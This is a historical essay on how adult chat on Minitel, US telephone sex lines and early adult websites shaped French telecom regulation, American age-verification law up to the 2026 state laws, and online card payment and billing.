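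Demand from Kiosque customers changed the physical network. On 18 June 1985, with calls above 2.5 million a day, Transpac's switches failed under the load, and rejected callers made things worse by redialling. The DGT temporarily restricted Kiosque traffic, raised its year-end target from 33 switches to 40, and set some aside for Minitel so that business data would travel separately. Hart blames people who came home from work and called leisure services at the same time. Chat was one of these services, but nobody seems to have recorded its part in the overload. Hart adds that the DGT slowed the delivery of terminals, so heavy use held back adoption for a while.

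### The reaction of 1987

Advertising made adult chat a public issue. According to Greenspun's *Computers and Sex in the 1980s (Minitel)* (2018), the twenty largest services took 85 per cent of connections to adult chat, so each company had a strong reason to make its name known. By the late 1980s, posters for these services were all over Paris. Opposition deputies and the press attacked the trade.

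Calls to 3615 services fell from 70.6 million in January to 52 million in November. The OECD attributes part of the fall to companies that blocked the number on their office terminals. An itemised bill showed that someone had called 3615 but not which service they had called. This anonymity had helped chat to grow, but it also meant that employers could not block chat without blocking services such as railway bookings, so the other 3615 services lost some of their business customers.

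Time spent on 3615 fell less sharply than calls did, from 34.4 million hours in 1987 to 32.6 million in 1988, while time on 3614 rose from 13.9 million to 19.5 million. Some customers may have switched to 3614, a cheaper number on which subscribers could use many of the same services.

Gérard Longuet, the minister responsible for telecommunications, objected more to who was profiting than to the content. He thought it immoral for the state to spend billions and carry the risk so that "a few bulletin-board services can enrich themselves shamelessly". He said the network should mainly serve firms that added to the nation's wealth.

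France Télécom had few legal tools. In July 1988 a Paris criminal court held that no existing law allowed the court to punish the director of an online service. But every company on Kiosque had a contract with France Télécom, which used those contracts to control the services. According to the minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Jonemann, in *Minitel*), France Télécom cancelled all 3,500 contracts at the start of 1988 and offered new ones, and 1,000 holders did not renew. The new contract required companies to monitor their services, identify themselves to users and follow a code of conduct. The code banned advertising for pornographic services and required companies to take care to protect minors.

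Carrel (1990), in *Les sages du Minitel*, an article in a France Télécom magazine, explains that a company had to watch the public parts of its service continuously and remove anything unlawful, such as false stock-market information or incitement to debauchery. The public parts included pseudonyms, personal profiles and small ads. Messages to one person counted as private correspondence, which the rules did not cover. Most of the sexual conversation presumably took place in these messages, so the code governed how the services presented themselves more than what people did on them.

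A commission of 55 people from parliament, the ministries and the industry drafted the code. A consultative committee, created by decree in October 1987, advised on particular cases. It had about fifteen members from the press, the service companies and users' associations, and a senior administrative judge chaired it. Before ending a contract, France Télécom had to send a formal notice and then ask for the committee's opinion, which was not binding. A company could challenge the final decision in an administrative court.

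The committee's secretary, Denis Delaunay, told Carrel that only 5 per cent of services caused problems and that companies ignored fewer than 10 per cent of formal notices. Only one company had ever brought a case to the committee itself. Delaunay had an interest in showing that the system worked, and the 5 per cent seems low compared with the minister's account, in which France Télécom had sent about 500 notices to the holders of roughly 2,500 contracts by late 1988. The difference may arise because one contract could cover several services. The figure for ignored notices is easier to believe, because most notices concerned advertising or a company's failure to identify itself, both of which are easy to correct. Neither figure measures what went on in the chat rooms. France Télécom did end some contracts, and an official reply to the deputy Callo mentions thirteen Minitel chat services cut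 off since December 1991.

Charging different prices for different numbers was only partly a moral reform, though the OECD lists it as one. The DGT had already announced in January 1986 that it was working on a choice of Kiosque rates, with the equipment due between mid-1986 and mid-1987. It expected competition between services to lower prices. The scandal may have influenced how France Télécom used the new rates, but it was not the reason for them.

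France Télécom also ran advertisements aimed at business and promoted separate numbers, such as 3616 and 3617, for professional services. Time on these numbers rose from under 0.2 million hours in 1987 to about 9.5 million in 1990. But total business use fell from 27 per cent of all time spent on Minitel in 1988 to 22.8 per cent in 1992. Chat's share shrank in those years more because the directory and other consumer services, such as travel, grew than because of the turn to business.

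### A tax that never raised a franc

Parliament also tried to tax adult chat. The finance law for 1988 imposed a 33 per cent tax on the receipts of pornographic 3615 services that advertised. The posts and telecommunications minister opposed the tax and won a year's delay, according to Boutin in *Politique fiscale*. The tax never took effect. Parliament replaced it in December 1989 and raised the rate to 50 per cent for 1992.

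It was difficult to decide who owed the tax, as the government explained in 1999 in reply to a later question by Brard with the same title as Isaac-Sibille's. Officials had to classify each service as pornographic before they could tax it, and in January 1992 they listed 28. The services' operators went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which in December 1993 struck down two provisions that the classification depended on, making the tax impossible to collect. The government concluded that a tax was the wrong tool for people who really wanted to end the trade. In October 2020, *Amendement n° I-CF1454*, by the deputy Saint-Martin (2020), proposed repealing the tax because the technology it applied to no longer existed, and the committee adopted the amendment.

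### What lasted

The contract rules were more successful than the tax. In 1999, more than eleven years after the scandal, a committee was still checking the content of online services and recommending disconnections to France Télécom. The rules also spread to paid telephone services, which the consultative committee covered from April 1988.

Adult chat did not prompt all of these rules. Under rules of January 1984, service companies already had to give their name and address and the name of the person responsible for the content. The duty to monitor public areas, the restrictions on advertising and the committee seem to be new. Carrel also mentions false information and overpriced services as abuses, so some such rules might have come anyway, but probably later and with less about advertising.

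There is little sign that open internet services inherited Minitel's rules. The OECD notes that websites in the late 1990s were trying similar measures, including codes of conduct, dispute procedures and filters that worked rather like Minitel's separate numbers. These are fairly obvious responses to the same problem, and the OECD doesn't claim that anyone copied them from France. The French rules also depended on a single company, France Télécom, controlling both access to the network and payment. Websites needed no contract with France Télécom, so it couldn't enforce its rules on them by cancelling one.

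Kiosque had a more direct successor on the internet, where France Télécom began offering the same billing by the minute in April 1996. Its chief executive saw the move to the web as a good opportunity for time charges. By then the OECD regarded Kiosque as the main obstacle to Minitel's growth, because slow services earned more than fast ones. IEEE Spectrum compares Kiosque to today's app stores, where one company also approves the sellers, collects the money and keeps a share. The two are very similar, but the article does not show that the designers of app stores had Minitel in mind, and it reports that Silicon Valley veterans tend to regard Minitel as an example of how not to build an online system.

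## Telephone sex lines and the first electronic age checks

American telephone companies ran a service much like Kiosque, in which callers dialled a special number, heard a recording and paid through their phone bill. Sex lines appeared in 1983 and within months were the service's most popular use. Many of the callers were children. While the French argument over adult chat was mostly about advertising and profit, the American one was about how sellers could establish the age of customers they couldn't see. Congress later applied the same methods of checking age to the web.

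### How 976 and 900 numbers worked

Numbers beginning with 976 were mostly local, and 900 numbers were national. Phone companies set up the 976 prefix for recorded information such as sports scores and weather reports, according to the law review article *Dial-a-Porn* (McKee, 1988). A single number could take up to 50,000 calls an hour.

Suppliers' earnings depended on the phone company. In New York a recorded sex message cost the caller the same as any other call, and the supplier received two cents, according to the Second Circuit federal appeals court's 1984 ruling in *Carlin Communications Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*. Pacific Bell opened a 976 service in California in August 1983. The supplier set the price and Pacific Bell collected it, according to a summary by the legal publisher Leagle. AT&T, the national long-distance company, charged 50 cents for a call to a 900 number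 and passed on two to five cents, David Disch reported in Christianity Today.

On live sex lines, callers talked to a person and had to give a credit card number before the conversation began. McKee considered these lines less controversial because nobody issued credit cards to children.

The first recorded sex line opened in New York in February 1983. New York Telephone had 21 channels for recorded messages, and the adult magazine High Society won one of them in a lottery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ways Sought to Restrict Access to 'Dial-a-Porn'*. Whoever leased a channel controlled what it played, most likely because a change in federal rules around the start of 1983 had ended phone companies' role in supplying the recordings. The break-up of AT&T, which the Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1991) links to the sex lines, took effect only in January 1984, when the New York line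 had been running for almost a year.

New York's first sex line might have come later if another company had won the lottery, but probably not by much, since Pacific Bell opened its own service to business subscribers only six months afterward.

### How much of the business was sex

In May 1983 the New York sex lines received 800,000 calls a day, while horse-race results, the next most popular service, received 79,000. Over the year to February 1984 the sex lines received 180 million calls. At two cents a call, the supplier would have earned about $3.6 million, or just under $10,000 a day, which matches the Los Angeles Times' figure for High Society's takings.

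The number of calls then fell quickly. The table uses figures that phone companies gave to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones and broadcasting. The figures appear in a later ruling by the same appeals court, the Second Circuit's *Carlin Communications, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1988). Those for 1984 and 1985 include New England as well as New York.

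| Period | Calls to sex lines per day | Share of all recorded-message calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | over 460,000 | 37.6% |
| 1984 | 266,000 | about 21% |
| January to April 1985 | 218,000 | about 16% |
| 1986 | under 165,000 | 12.9% |

McKee attributes the decline in sex calls to fading interest. Regulation can't explain much of it, because the court set aside the first two sets of federal rules. Calls to other recordings in New York rose from about 23 million a month in 1983 to about 34 million in 1986. Pornography's share of videotape sales had fallen mainly because the rest of the market grew, but sex calls fell in number as well as in share.

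In California, by contrast, sex lines brought in more than 60 per cent of 976 revenue late in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Firms Must Offer Blocking of Pay Services*. The newspaper expected total 976 revenue to pass $85 million that year, with 4.5 million calls a month, or around $1.60 a call. Part of the difference comes from pricing. In New York a sex call cost no more than a weather report, so the sex lines' share depended only on the number of calls, while Californian suppliers could charge more for sex.

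National estimates are less reliable. The Los Angeles Times' *High Court Strikes Down Federal Dial-a-Porn Ban* put sex-line revenue at $2 billion a year in 1989, but the same newspaper's *Selective Blocking of 'Dial-a-Porn' Approved* put revenue from all pay-per-call numbers at nearly $500 million. The larger figure may include live lines that callers paid for by card.

Recorded phone services carried weather, sport and prayers before they carried pornography. In California, pornography probably made them much more profitable, at least for a few years.

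### The federal rules

Many of the complaints came from parents whose children had run up large phone bills. Peter Cohalan, the head of Suffolk County in New York, sued the FCC and Carlin Communications, the High Society affiliate that ran the lines. He and Thomas Bliley, a Republican congressman from Virginia, also asked the FCC to shut the service down, but the FCC concluded that federal law did not restrict it. Bliley then attached an amendment to the FCC's funding bill, which became law in December 1983.

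The amendment extended section 223 of the Communications Act, which dealt with obscene telephone calls, to commercial sex recordings. It covered obscene messages, which the American constitution does not protect, and indecent ones, which are sexually explicit but not obscene and which adults have a right to hear. Suppliers had a defence against prosecution if they kept out callers under eighteen by methods the FCC would specify.

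In June 1984 the FCC gave telephone sex lines a choice between operating only from 9 p.m. to 8 a.m. Eastern Time and requiring payment by credit card before the message began. The card option suited live lines, which already charged cards and had operators to take the numbers. Recorded lines could not use it, because their callers paid later through the phone bill. Carlin complained that this was arbitrary, but the court thought it reasonable because checking cards cost the live lines nothing extra.

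The court nevertheless struck down the limit on hours that November, because it kept adults from calling during the day but did not stop children from calling at night.

In October 1985 the FCC replaced the limit with a choice between card payment and an access code. Access codes did not work in New York, where the recording network carried sound in only one direction and callers could not enter them. The court also thought the FCC had given too little attention to devices parents could install at home to block calls.

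The rules of 1987 gave suppliers three options:

- payment by credit card before the message;
- an access code, which the supplier posted to a customer after checking a written application for evidence of age, and cancelled if a minor used it;
- scrambled sound, which a caller could hear only through a descrambler costing about $15.

The FCC rejected the home blocking device because a child could unplug it and few parents would buy it. Ameritech, a group of Midwestern phone companies, had surveyed households with children. When no price was given, more than 70 per cent were interested in blocking, but at 75 cents a month, no more than 5.4 per cent said they would definitely buy it. The FCC calculated that devices for one family in twenty would cost $37.5 million. If suppliers paid a third of that, each of the hundred or so in business would owe about $125,000.

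Access codes were expensive too. In New York, a supplier that wanted 50 to 100 two-way circuits would pay up to $73,000 at the start and $6,000 to $12,000 a month afterwards. Carlin earned two cents a call, so it would need 600,000 calls to cover a monthly charge of $12,000. It could afford that because it was taking 500,000 calls a day across seventeen cities, but McKee notes that tiny companies or individuals ran many 976 lines, so the rules may well have favoured the largest seller.

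Carlin argued that adults would not apply for a code because they wanted to stay anonymous. The FCC replied that callers to live lines already gave their names when they paid by card, with no sign that this put them off. This evidence was weak because it covered only callers who had chosen to pay by card, not those who had hung up. But the court accepted it and upheld the rules in January 1988.

The first electronic age check therefore came fairly directly from how live sex lines collected money. Suppliers took payment by card, and the FCC then treated the card as proof of age.

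### Blocking calls at the exchange

Late in 1987, California's Public Utilities Commission ordered phone companies to block 976 numbers at the exchange for any customer who asked. Households would pay no more than $2, and message suppliers would pay the rest of the cost, which Pacific Bell put at $20 a household.

A survey had suggested that up to 1.1 million Californian households would want blocking even at $5. By the time the commission cut the charge to a penny, just over 180,000 Pacific Bell customers had asked for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PUC Lowers Charge to Block 976 Dial-a-Porn to a Penny*. That was about 2.6 per cent of the company's seven million residential customers, which is closer to Ameritech's findings than to the Californian survey's.

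Parents' complaints about Dial-a-Santa and chat lines for teenagers also led to the order. Pacific Bell already had to refund a customer's first unauthorised calls, and those refunds came to a tenth of all 976 billings, a loss similar to the chargebacks that card merchants face. So some form of blocking would probably have come without pornography, though perhaps more slowly.

Californian families who blocked the sex lines also lost the useful services, as did French companies that blocked 3615 on their office Minitels. The commission later approved a system of 900 numbers in which sex lines had their own prefix, so customers could block only those.

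Phone companies also tried to drop the sex lines. Pacific Bell called some of the messages repugnant, but a federal judge barred California's phone companies from disconnecting lines for obscenity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dial-a-Porn Wins Ruling on Phone Use*. He held that the state must prosecute suppliers under its obscenity laws or set up a system of permits. Mountain Bell had more success. The Los Angeles Times' *Phone Firms Can Ban 'Dial-a-Porn' Lines, Court Says* reports that an appeals court found the company had acted unconstitutionally when it cut off Carlin under threat from a county prosecutor, but that as a private company it could adopt its own policy against all sex lines.

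Because federal rules did not allow AT&T to refuse only the pornographers, it decided to stop paying every supplier of recordings on its 900 numbers. Its vice-chairman, Charles Marshall, said that "eliminating the economic incentive" should help. The plan, which needed the FCC's approval, would also have ended payments to the sports and opinion-poll lines, so AT&T offered those customers other arrangements. California had to give the sex lines a separate prefix, which shows that they did not disappear from 900 numbers.

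### The failed ban

In April 1988, three months after the appeals court approved the FCC's rules, Congress banned indecent as well as obscene commercial messages for callers of any age. *Anti Dial-a-Porn Act of 1989*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, describes the timing as curious. Sable Communications, a Californian supplier, sued.

In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices found the ban on indecent telephone messages unconstitutional, and six upheld the ban on obscene ones. The government relied on an earlier case in which the Court had allowed the FCC to act against an indecent radio broadcast. The justices considered the telephone different because a listener has to take deliberate steps to hear a message, while a broadcast can enter the home without warning. They also found no evidence that children would have got round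 the FCC's rules. According to an extract of the opinion published by Oxford University Press, the FCC had judged its card, code and scrambling rules "a satisfactory solution".

But there was little evidence either way, because the rules had hardly been tried. The FCC's first enforcement case ended with a $50,000 fine for Audio Enterprises, a California company that had not set up the required safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC Forces Company to Stop Dial-a-Porn, Pay Fine of $50,000*. The case shows that a supplier could ignore the checks, but not how well they worked when used.

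Congress then required customers to request access to sex lines in writing, and the appeals court in New York upheld that law in 1991. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that the law could be fatal to the industry, which depended on impulse calls.

In the legal disputes over telephone sex lines, the Sable decision strengthened adults' right to indecent material, but the FCC's rules also gave lawmakers a court-approved way to restrict access by age.

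### A rule about prices

The Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act of 1992 dealt with another complaint, that callers did not know what a call would cost. It required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write rules for pay-per-call services, and the rules took effect in November 1993. According to the FTC's guide for businesses, an advertisement had to give the price next to the phone number. An advertisement for a ten-minute recording at $2.95 a minute also had to give the total, $29.50.

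Companies could not aim 900 numbers at children under twelve unless the service was educational, and advertisements aimed at under-eighteens had to tell them to get a parent's permission. The guide's examples of themes that appeal to children include Santa and the Easter Bunny, which suggests the children's lines worried regulators as much as the sex lines did. The rule would probably have come about without pornography.

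The rule did not cover local 976 numbers. It also excluded most calls charged to credit cards, because card customers could already dispute a bill under other laws. Sellers of live phone sex who had always taken cards therefore had little to change.

### From the telephone to the web

In the Communications Decency Act of 1996, Congress extended the ban on indecent messages to the internet by amending section 223, the same section that covered sex lines. The act applied whether or not a user had "placed the call or initiated the communication", according to a court ruling reproduced on the University of Oregon's *J385*, a course website on communication law. This wording resembles the House committee's 1983 explanation that obscene messages were illegal "without regard to whether the sender of the message initiated the call". Internet users don't place a call to a web page, so the phrase is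 good evidence that the drafters worked from the telephone law.

Congress also continued to pair an offence with a defence for sellers who checked ages, and did so for commercial websites in the Child Online Protection Act of 1998.

| Rule | Who it covered | What protected the seller |
|---|---|---|
| FCC rules, 1987 | Telephone sex lines | Card payment, a posted access code, or scrambling |
| Communications Decency Act, 1996 | Anyone sending or displaying indecent material online where minors could get it | A verified credit card, a debit account, an adult access code or an adult PIN; or other effective measures taken in good faith |
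| Child Online Protection Act, 1998 | Commercial websites with material harmful to minors | A credit card, a debit account, an adult access code or an adult PIN; a digital certificate of age; or other reasonable and feasible measures |

Credit cards and access codes appear in all three sets of rules. By 1998 the law no longer required sites to verify the card, and it no longer mentioned scrambling, though digital certificates were also a technical way to admit only adults.

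The sex lines seem to have affected how Congress wrote the law more than whether it passed one. Without them, Congress would probably still have thought of using card numbers to check age, since adult websites were already asking for them. But it would not have had an existing offence and defence to draw on, or a Supreme Court opinion suggesting that such checks were an acceptable alternative to a ban.

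The courts blocked both acts. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions of the 1996 act, relying partly on Sable. Sex lines all charged for their messages, but the act also covered people who published for free, many of whom could not afford to check credit cards. Adults without a card could also have lost access to material they had a right to see.

Congress limited the 1998 act to commercial sites, but a court blocked it before it took effect. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the act was probably unconstitutional, mainly because the government had not shown that filtering software on home computers would work less well than the act. The FCC had won the same argument about home blocking devices in 1988, with a survey and a cost estimate as evidence. After a trial, a federal court permanently barred enforcement of the act in 2007, and the Supreme Court refused the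 government's final appeal in 2009.

### Adult Check

The government had a working example of an online age check. Adult Check, run by the Californian company Cybernet Ventures, used customers' credit card accounts to control access to adult websites. The ACLU's *Internet Porn Law Creates Strange Bedfellows*, a 1999 summary of a Los Angeles Times report, says that it covered some 50,000 sites and had more than 3 million paying customers. It was also a source of income for thousands of the sites. Cybernet handled both payment and access for websites, roughly as the phone company had for recorded lines.

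The government called Laith Alsarraf, Cybernet's 20-year-old founder, as one of its main witnesses in defence of the 1998 act. He acknowledged that the act would help his business. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which brought the case, pointed out that the government was relying on someone who earned his living by bringing customers to pornography. The customer figure may be too high, since it appears to come from the company, but even a third of that number would mean that many people were willing to give a card number to see pornography.

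It would not show that visitors to other websites would do so. Rick Groman, who ran a stock photography company with a few nudes in its collection, expected a barrier to cost him 30 to 50 per cent of his visitors. Donna Hoffman, an internet researcher at Vanderbilt University, cited surveys in which 75 per cent of people refused to register even for non-adult sites. Groman had an interest in giving a high estimate, but it is plausible that the two groups of visitors differed, because people looking for pornography in 1999 expected a payment page and people looking for photographs of mountains did not. The government was repeating the FCC's mistake of treating callers to live lines as evidence about everyone else.

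With Adult Check, the law and the pornography trade reinforced each other. The 1996 act probably gave websites a reason to use adult codes, though they also had a commercial reason to collect card numbers. By the time Congress passed the 1998 act, a company was already selling a service that fitted the act's list of accepted age checks.

### Paxton and the state laws

The current round of age-check laws began in January 2023 with a Louisiana law that lets people sue a commercial website that doesn't check visitors' ages if more than a third of its content is pornographic. Texas passed a similar law that year, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, and the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade body, challenged it.

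On 27 June 2025, in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton, the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law by six votes to three. The justices disagreed mainly about how strictly to examine it. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that no less restrictive measure would achieve its aim, and the 1998 act had failed that test. The majority applied a more lenient test, intermediate scrutiny, because in its view the law "only incidentally burdens the protected speech of adults", as Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech* reports. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan argued that strict scrutiny had to apply because the law restricted adults' access to protected speech based on its content.

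The sex-line cases suggest that this dispute mattered less to the Texas law's survival than it might seem. The court that upheld the FCC's rules in 1988 also applied a demanding test, requiring the government to show that nothing less restrictive would work. Texas might have met the same standard, but it would have needed to produce the evidence.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Texas required only "established verification methods already in use by pornographic sites and other industries" (Howe, 2025, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*). The appeals court reasoned similarly in 1984, when it noted that live lines already took cards. In both cases, judges thought a check reasonable partly because the trade was already using it. This looks like a common way to measure a legal burden, so the Court need not have borrowed it from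 the telephone cases.

The state laws draw less on the telephone rules than the federal acts did. Texas accepts digital identity cards, government-issued identity documents, or records of transactions such as mortgages and employment, according to AVPA's *State laws for adult content* (2026), a list kept by the trade association of age-check companies. None of the list's summaries includes credit cards. Super Lawyers' *Pornography Age Verification Laws* (2026), from a legal directory, says sites can sometimes accept them but calls them unreliable because minors can use their parents' cards. McKee assumed in 1988 that children had no access to credit cards.

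Asking for identification is also much older than the phone lines. In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld a law against selling sexual magazines to minors, and the court that approved the FCC's rules compared them to keeping such magazines behind covers in a shop. Louisiana's legislators could have taken the idea from the identification checks in bars. Sex lines, through the federal acts, may have given them confidence that a seller could carry out such a check remotely, but that influence is hard to separate from the effect of thirty years of online shopping.

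AVPA counted 27 states with age laws for adult websites in September 2026. The privacy site State of Surveillance rechecked the list on 23 November and found the same number (*Age Verification and Pornography Laws by State (2026)*, 2026), and the Free Speech Coalition also counts 27. AVPA represents the sellers of age checks and the Free Speech Coalition represents companies that have to buy them, so their agreement makes the number fairly reliable. By AVPA's dates, eighteen of the laws were in force before the Paxton ruling and nine have taken effect since, though at least three of those nine had passed before it.

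Enforcement is uneven. Missouri's law took effect on 28 August 2026, but Pornhub had already left the state because of the attorney general's earlier rules, according to Kellogg's *Age verification law for porn sites now in effect in Missouri* (2026). Utah planned to begin enforcing its expanded law on 2 November, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation. A judge had put on hold the part that holds sites responsible when users avoid the checks with virtual private networks, which hide their location, KSL's *Utah to start enforcing its law requiring porn sites to verify ages* reports. Utah has also imposed a 2 per cent tax on adult websites. Its officials will have to decide which sites are pornographic, the same problem that made France's tax on adult chat fail.

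Aylo, which owns Pornhub, would like age checks to happen on the user's device. That would move the work from the seller to the customer's equipment, as the home blocking box would have done in 1987. Two states have moved in this direction. Since August 2026 North Dakota has required device makers, operating systems and app stores to estimate a user's age and send a signal to websites, and a similar California law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

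Age checks are also spreading to services that are not pornographic. New rules for social media in California and New York are due to begin in January 2027, according to *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026), and some AI companies now predict a chatbot user's age from behaviour. The social media rules come mostly from concern about how the services affect children, and legislators would probably have adopted age checks even if High Society had never started its telephone sex line.

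## Adult websites and card payments on the early web

The federal laws that treated a card number as proof of age assumed that adults would type one into a website. Hardly anyone had done so before 1994. By 2000 credit cards accounted for about 98.5 per cent of online payments, according to a research firm's figure in PayPal's *S-1* (2002), a prospectus filed that June. Popular histories often credit pornographers with the growth of online card payments, because they had customers who would pay online when few other sellers did.

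### What an online card payment needs

A website that takes cards needs encryption, which scrambles the card number so that nobody can read it on its way from the customer's computer. It also needs authorisation, in which the banking network checks that the card is valid, has enough credit and is not on a list of stolen cards. *Payment systems for eCommerce* (Strom, 1999) describes a further stage, capture, in which the network approves and posts the payment.

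The seller reaches this network through a merchant account, a bank account that can receive card payments. Small firms found these hard to get. Many had to fill in a loan application and give a personal guarantee, because the bank was taking a risk. If a customer disputes a payment, the customer's bank can reverse it, which is called a chargeback. The seller normally bears the loss, but if the seller has disappeared or has no money, the seller's bank has to pay.

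Mail-order firms and live telephone sex lines had for years taken cards without seeing them, so authorisation, merchant accounts and rules for disputes already existed. The web mainly lacked encryption.

### Who made the parts

The American government opened the internet to ordinary commercial traffic in 1993. According to the website The History of the Web, three groups began offering ways to pay securely in August 1994. Dan Kohn, an American student, ran NetMarket with friends from a rented house in New Hampshire. They combined a web browser with an encryption program, and an old college friend phoned Kohn for help with the software, then used it to buy a Sting CD. Enterprise Integration Technologies (EIT) added encryption to the web's own protocol, so that customers would not need special software, and tested it on a shop that sold computer parts.

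Dan Lynch and Steve Crocker, both internet veterans, started CyberCash, probably in August 1994. Its Wallet program kept a customer's card details encrypted on the customer's own computer, and the seller could pass them on for payment without reading them. Shoppers probably couldn't use the system until later, since Crocker, Boesch and colleagues were still presenting it at a conference in 1995 (*CyberCash*).

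| Date | Development | Who made it | Adult sites' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1994 | Encrypted sale of a CD | NetMarket | No sign of any |
| August 1994 | S-HTTP, encryption within the web's protocol | EIT | No sign of any |
| 1994 | Codes that stood in for card numbers | First Virtual | Probably early customers |
| Early 1995 | SSL, encryption built into the browser | Netscape | Early users |
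| 1995 | Wallet, for card payments | CyberCash | Important early customers |
| October 1996 | CyberCoin, for very small payments | CyberCash | Possibly customers |
| Late 1990s | SET, a standard to hide card numbers from sellers | Banks and IBM | No sign of any |

SSL, from the browser company Netscape, won because it needed no extra software and worked with cards that people already had. It protected the card number only in transit, so the seller could still store it. SET would have fixed this, but Strom reported in 1999 that it had not caught on, and blamed banks for wanting perfect security even if that made the system hard to use.

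Adult sites mattered most to the companies that tried to replace cards or hide card details. Strom recalled that pornography merchants were the biggest initial market for digital money because they wanted to guarantee their customers' anonymity. According to The History of the Web, CyberCash also did best with pornography and gambling sites, some of which had been taking payment through 900 numbers.

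With CyberCoin, CyberCash tried to handle payments too small for a card. When CyberCoin launched, Hilzenrath's *CyberCash* (1996) described someone buying casino tips for 50 cents, with 42 cents going to the seller. The San Jose Mercury News saw it as a way for publishers to charge a few cents a page.

Too few other people wanted what CyberCoin offered. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Boom then Bust* (1999) concluded that the public had never demanded anonymity or tiny payments, and that Visa and MasterCard had reassured shoppers by advertising the low limits on cardholders' liability. CyberCash filed for bankruptcy in 2001. Adult sites were therefore among the best customers for payment systems that failed, but were only early users of card payments, which succeeded.

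Money from adult customers could still have mattered if it kept CyberCash going until 1999, by which time the company had also become a leading supplier of the software that linked ordinary online shops to the banks. But without figures for those customers' share of its revenue, this is only a possibility. The first secure sales were of CDs and computer parts, and 1-800-Flowers had been selling through the online service CompuServe since 1992, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Electronic Marketplace*. Card payments on the web would probably have arrived at about the same time without pornography.

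### Richard Gordon's company

Popular accounts of the adult web also name pioneers, including Richard Gordon, a Los Angeles businessman whose company, Electronic Card Systems, supposedly let adult sites take cards. Press reports from the time describe a broader business. American Banker's *Firm Building Private Authentication Service To Fight On-Line Fraud* reports that most of Gordon's clients were mail-order or telephone-order firms new to selling online. Los Angeles Business Journal's *R.j. Gordon & Co* describes a service for television and internet sellers that predicted whether they would get paid, based on how heavily someone was using a card and whether it was in use elsewhere.

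Neither report mentions adult sites, but Gordon may still have had adult clients, since he had good reason not to discuss them with a bankers' newspaper. The reports do show where his methods came from. In 1989 a company selling telephone entertainment, such as psychics and horoscopes, hired him to deal with its chargebacks. He rang several hundred customers who had disputed their bills. Some had not recognised the charge, and others routinely asked their banks to cancel small ones. Gordon was therefore working on chargebacks, which later troubled adult websites, about five years before any such sites existed.

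### Eight per cent and 69 per cent

E-Commerce Times (2000) gives two estimates of the size of the adult web. Forrester found in 1998 that adult material made up 8 per cent of all online sales. In May 1999 another research firm, Datamonitor, put it at 69 per cent of the market for paid online services. The percentages differ because the firms measured adult material against different totals.

| | Forrester | Datamonitor |
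|---|---|---|
| Market measured | All online sales | Paid online services in the US and Western Europe |
| Size of that market | About $10 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Adult share | 8% | 69% |
| Adult sales | About $800 million | About $970 million |

The $10 billion comes from the Forrester figures that Computerworld reported. The two estimates of adult sales are close, considering that the firms covered different places and perhaps different years. But both may rely on the same weak sources, because most adult companies were private and published no accounts.

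Danni's Hard Drive, a site that the former dancer Danni Ashe started in 1995, said it had 27,000 members paying $19.95 a month. That would bring in about $6.5 million a year, which fits its reported revenue of $5.2 million in 1999 and its forecast of $7 million for 2000. An analyst at the research firm IDC thought many other sites exaggerated their profits.

The 8 per cent figure matters for payment systems in general. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was selling about as much online as all the adult sites together. It had just passed $1 billion a year in online sales to other businesses when Young (1998) reported on the adult trade in *Sex sites fuel Web payoff*.

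Adult sites probably accounted for a larger share of payments than of the money spent, because each payment was small. If an adult charge averaged $20 and other purchases averaged $55, the average PayPal payment in early 2002, then 8 per cent of the money would have meant about 19 per cent of the payments. The engineers and banks handling those payments may have learned more from adult customers than one would expect from the sites' share of the money.

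By Datamonitor's figures, adult sites took 69 per cent of spending on paid online services, and everyone else, including news and games sites, shared about $430 million. Adult sites therefore had by far the most experience of persuading people to pay for something they could only look at on a screen.

### What adult sites did advance

Subscriptions are the best example. Many other sites tried charging visitors but soon gave up, whereas a Datamonitor manager noted that an adult site could keep its old pictures and just add new ones. The law also encouraged memberships. *Internet History, Porn, and the Altered Sexual Marketplace*, an Institute for Family Studies review of a book by the journalist Samantha Cole, describes how hundreds of adult sites began selling card memberships as an age check after the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Jen Peterson and Dave Miller, a couple who posted pictures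 of themselves, charged $10 for three months and made $20,000 in their first three weeks, so about 2,000 people must have joined.

The adult industry did not invent online subscriptions. Services such as CompuServe already charged for access, and The Wall Street Journal began charging for its website in 1996. Before the web, some computer bulletin boards, which users dialled into directly, also sold subscriptions. The Internet History Podcast reports that one of them, Exec-PC, earned $2 million a year by 1993 from more than 30,000 subscribers, but its owner boasted of its adult collection, so it hardly shows that subscriptions sold without pornography. Adult sites probably did more than anyone else to make the monthly card charge familiar on the web, but others would have adopted it anyway.

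Billing firms are a stronger case. Companies such as iBill and CCBill took customers' payments through their own merchant accounts and passed the money to the sites, keeping 12 to 20 per cent. That was $2.40 to $4 on a $20 subscription, compared with 88 cents at PayPal's standard rate in 2002. Sites paid this much because most were too small or too risky to get a merchant account from a bank. Young counted about 28,000 adult sites in January 1998, and eWeek's *Scorned Porn* gives an industry estimate of roughly $1 billion for their 1997 sales, or $36,000 a site. Internet Entertainment Group, one of the largest, took in $20 million, so a typical site must have made much less than the average.

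CCBill's managers told Finance Magnates' *Gary Jackson Managing VP Sales Internet Markets and Jeff Adams* that some of its merchants had been with it since 1998, a year before PayPal launched. But telephone companies had collected money for small suppliers in the same way since the early 1980s. PayPal began as a way for people to email each other money, and added business accounts in June 2000 when it saw that many of the recipients were sellers. The podcast's host, who is generous to the adult industry, accepts that the industry's billing firms did not lead directly to PayPal.

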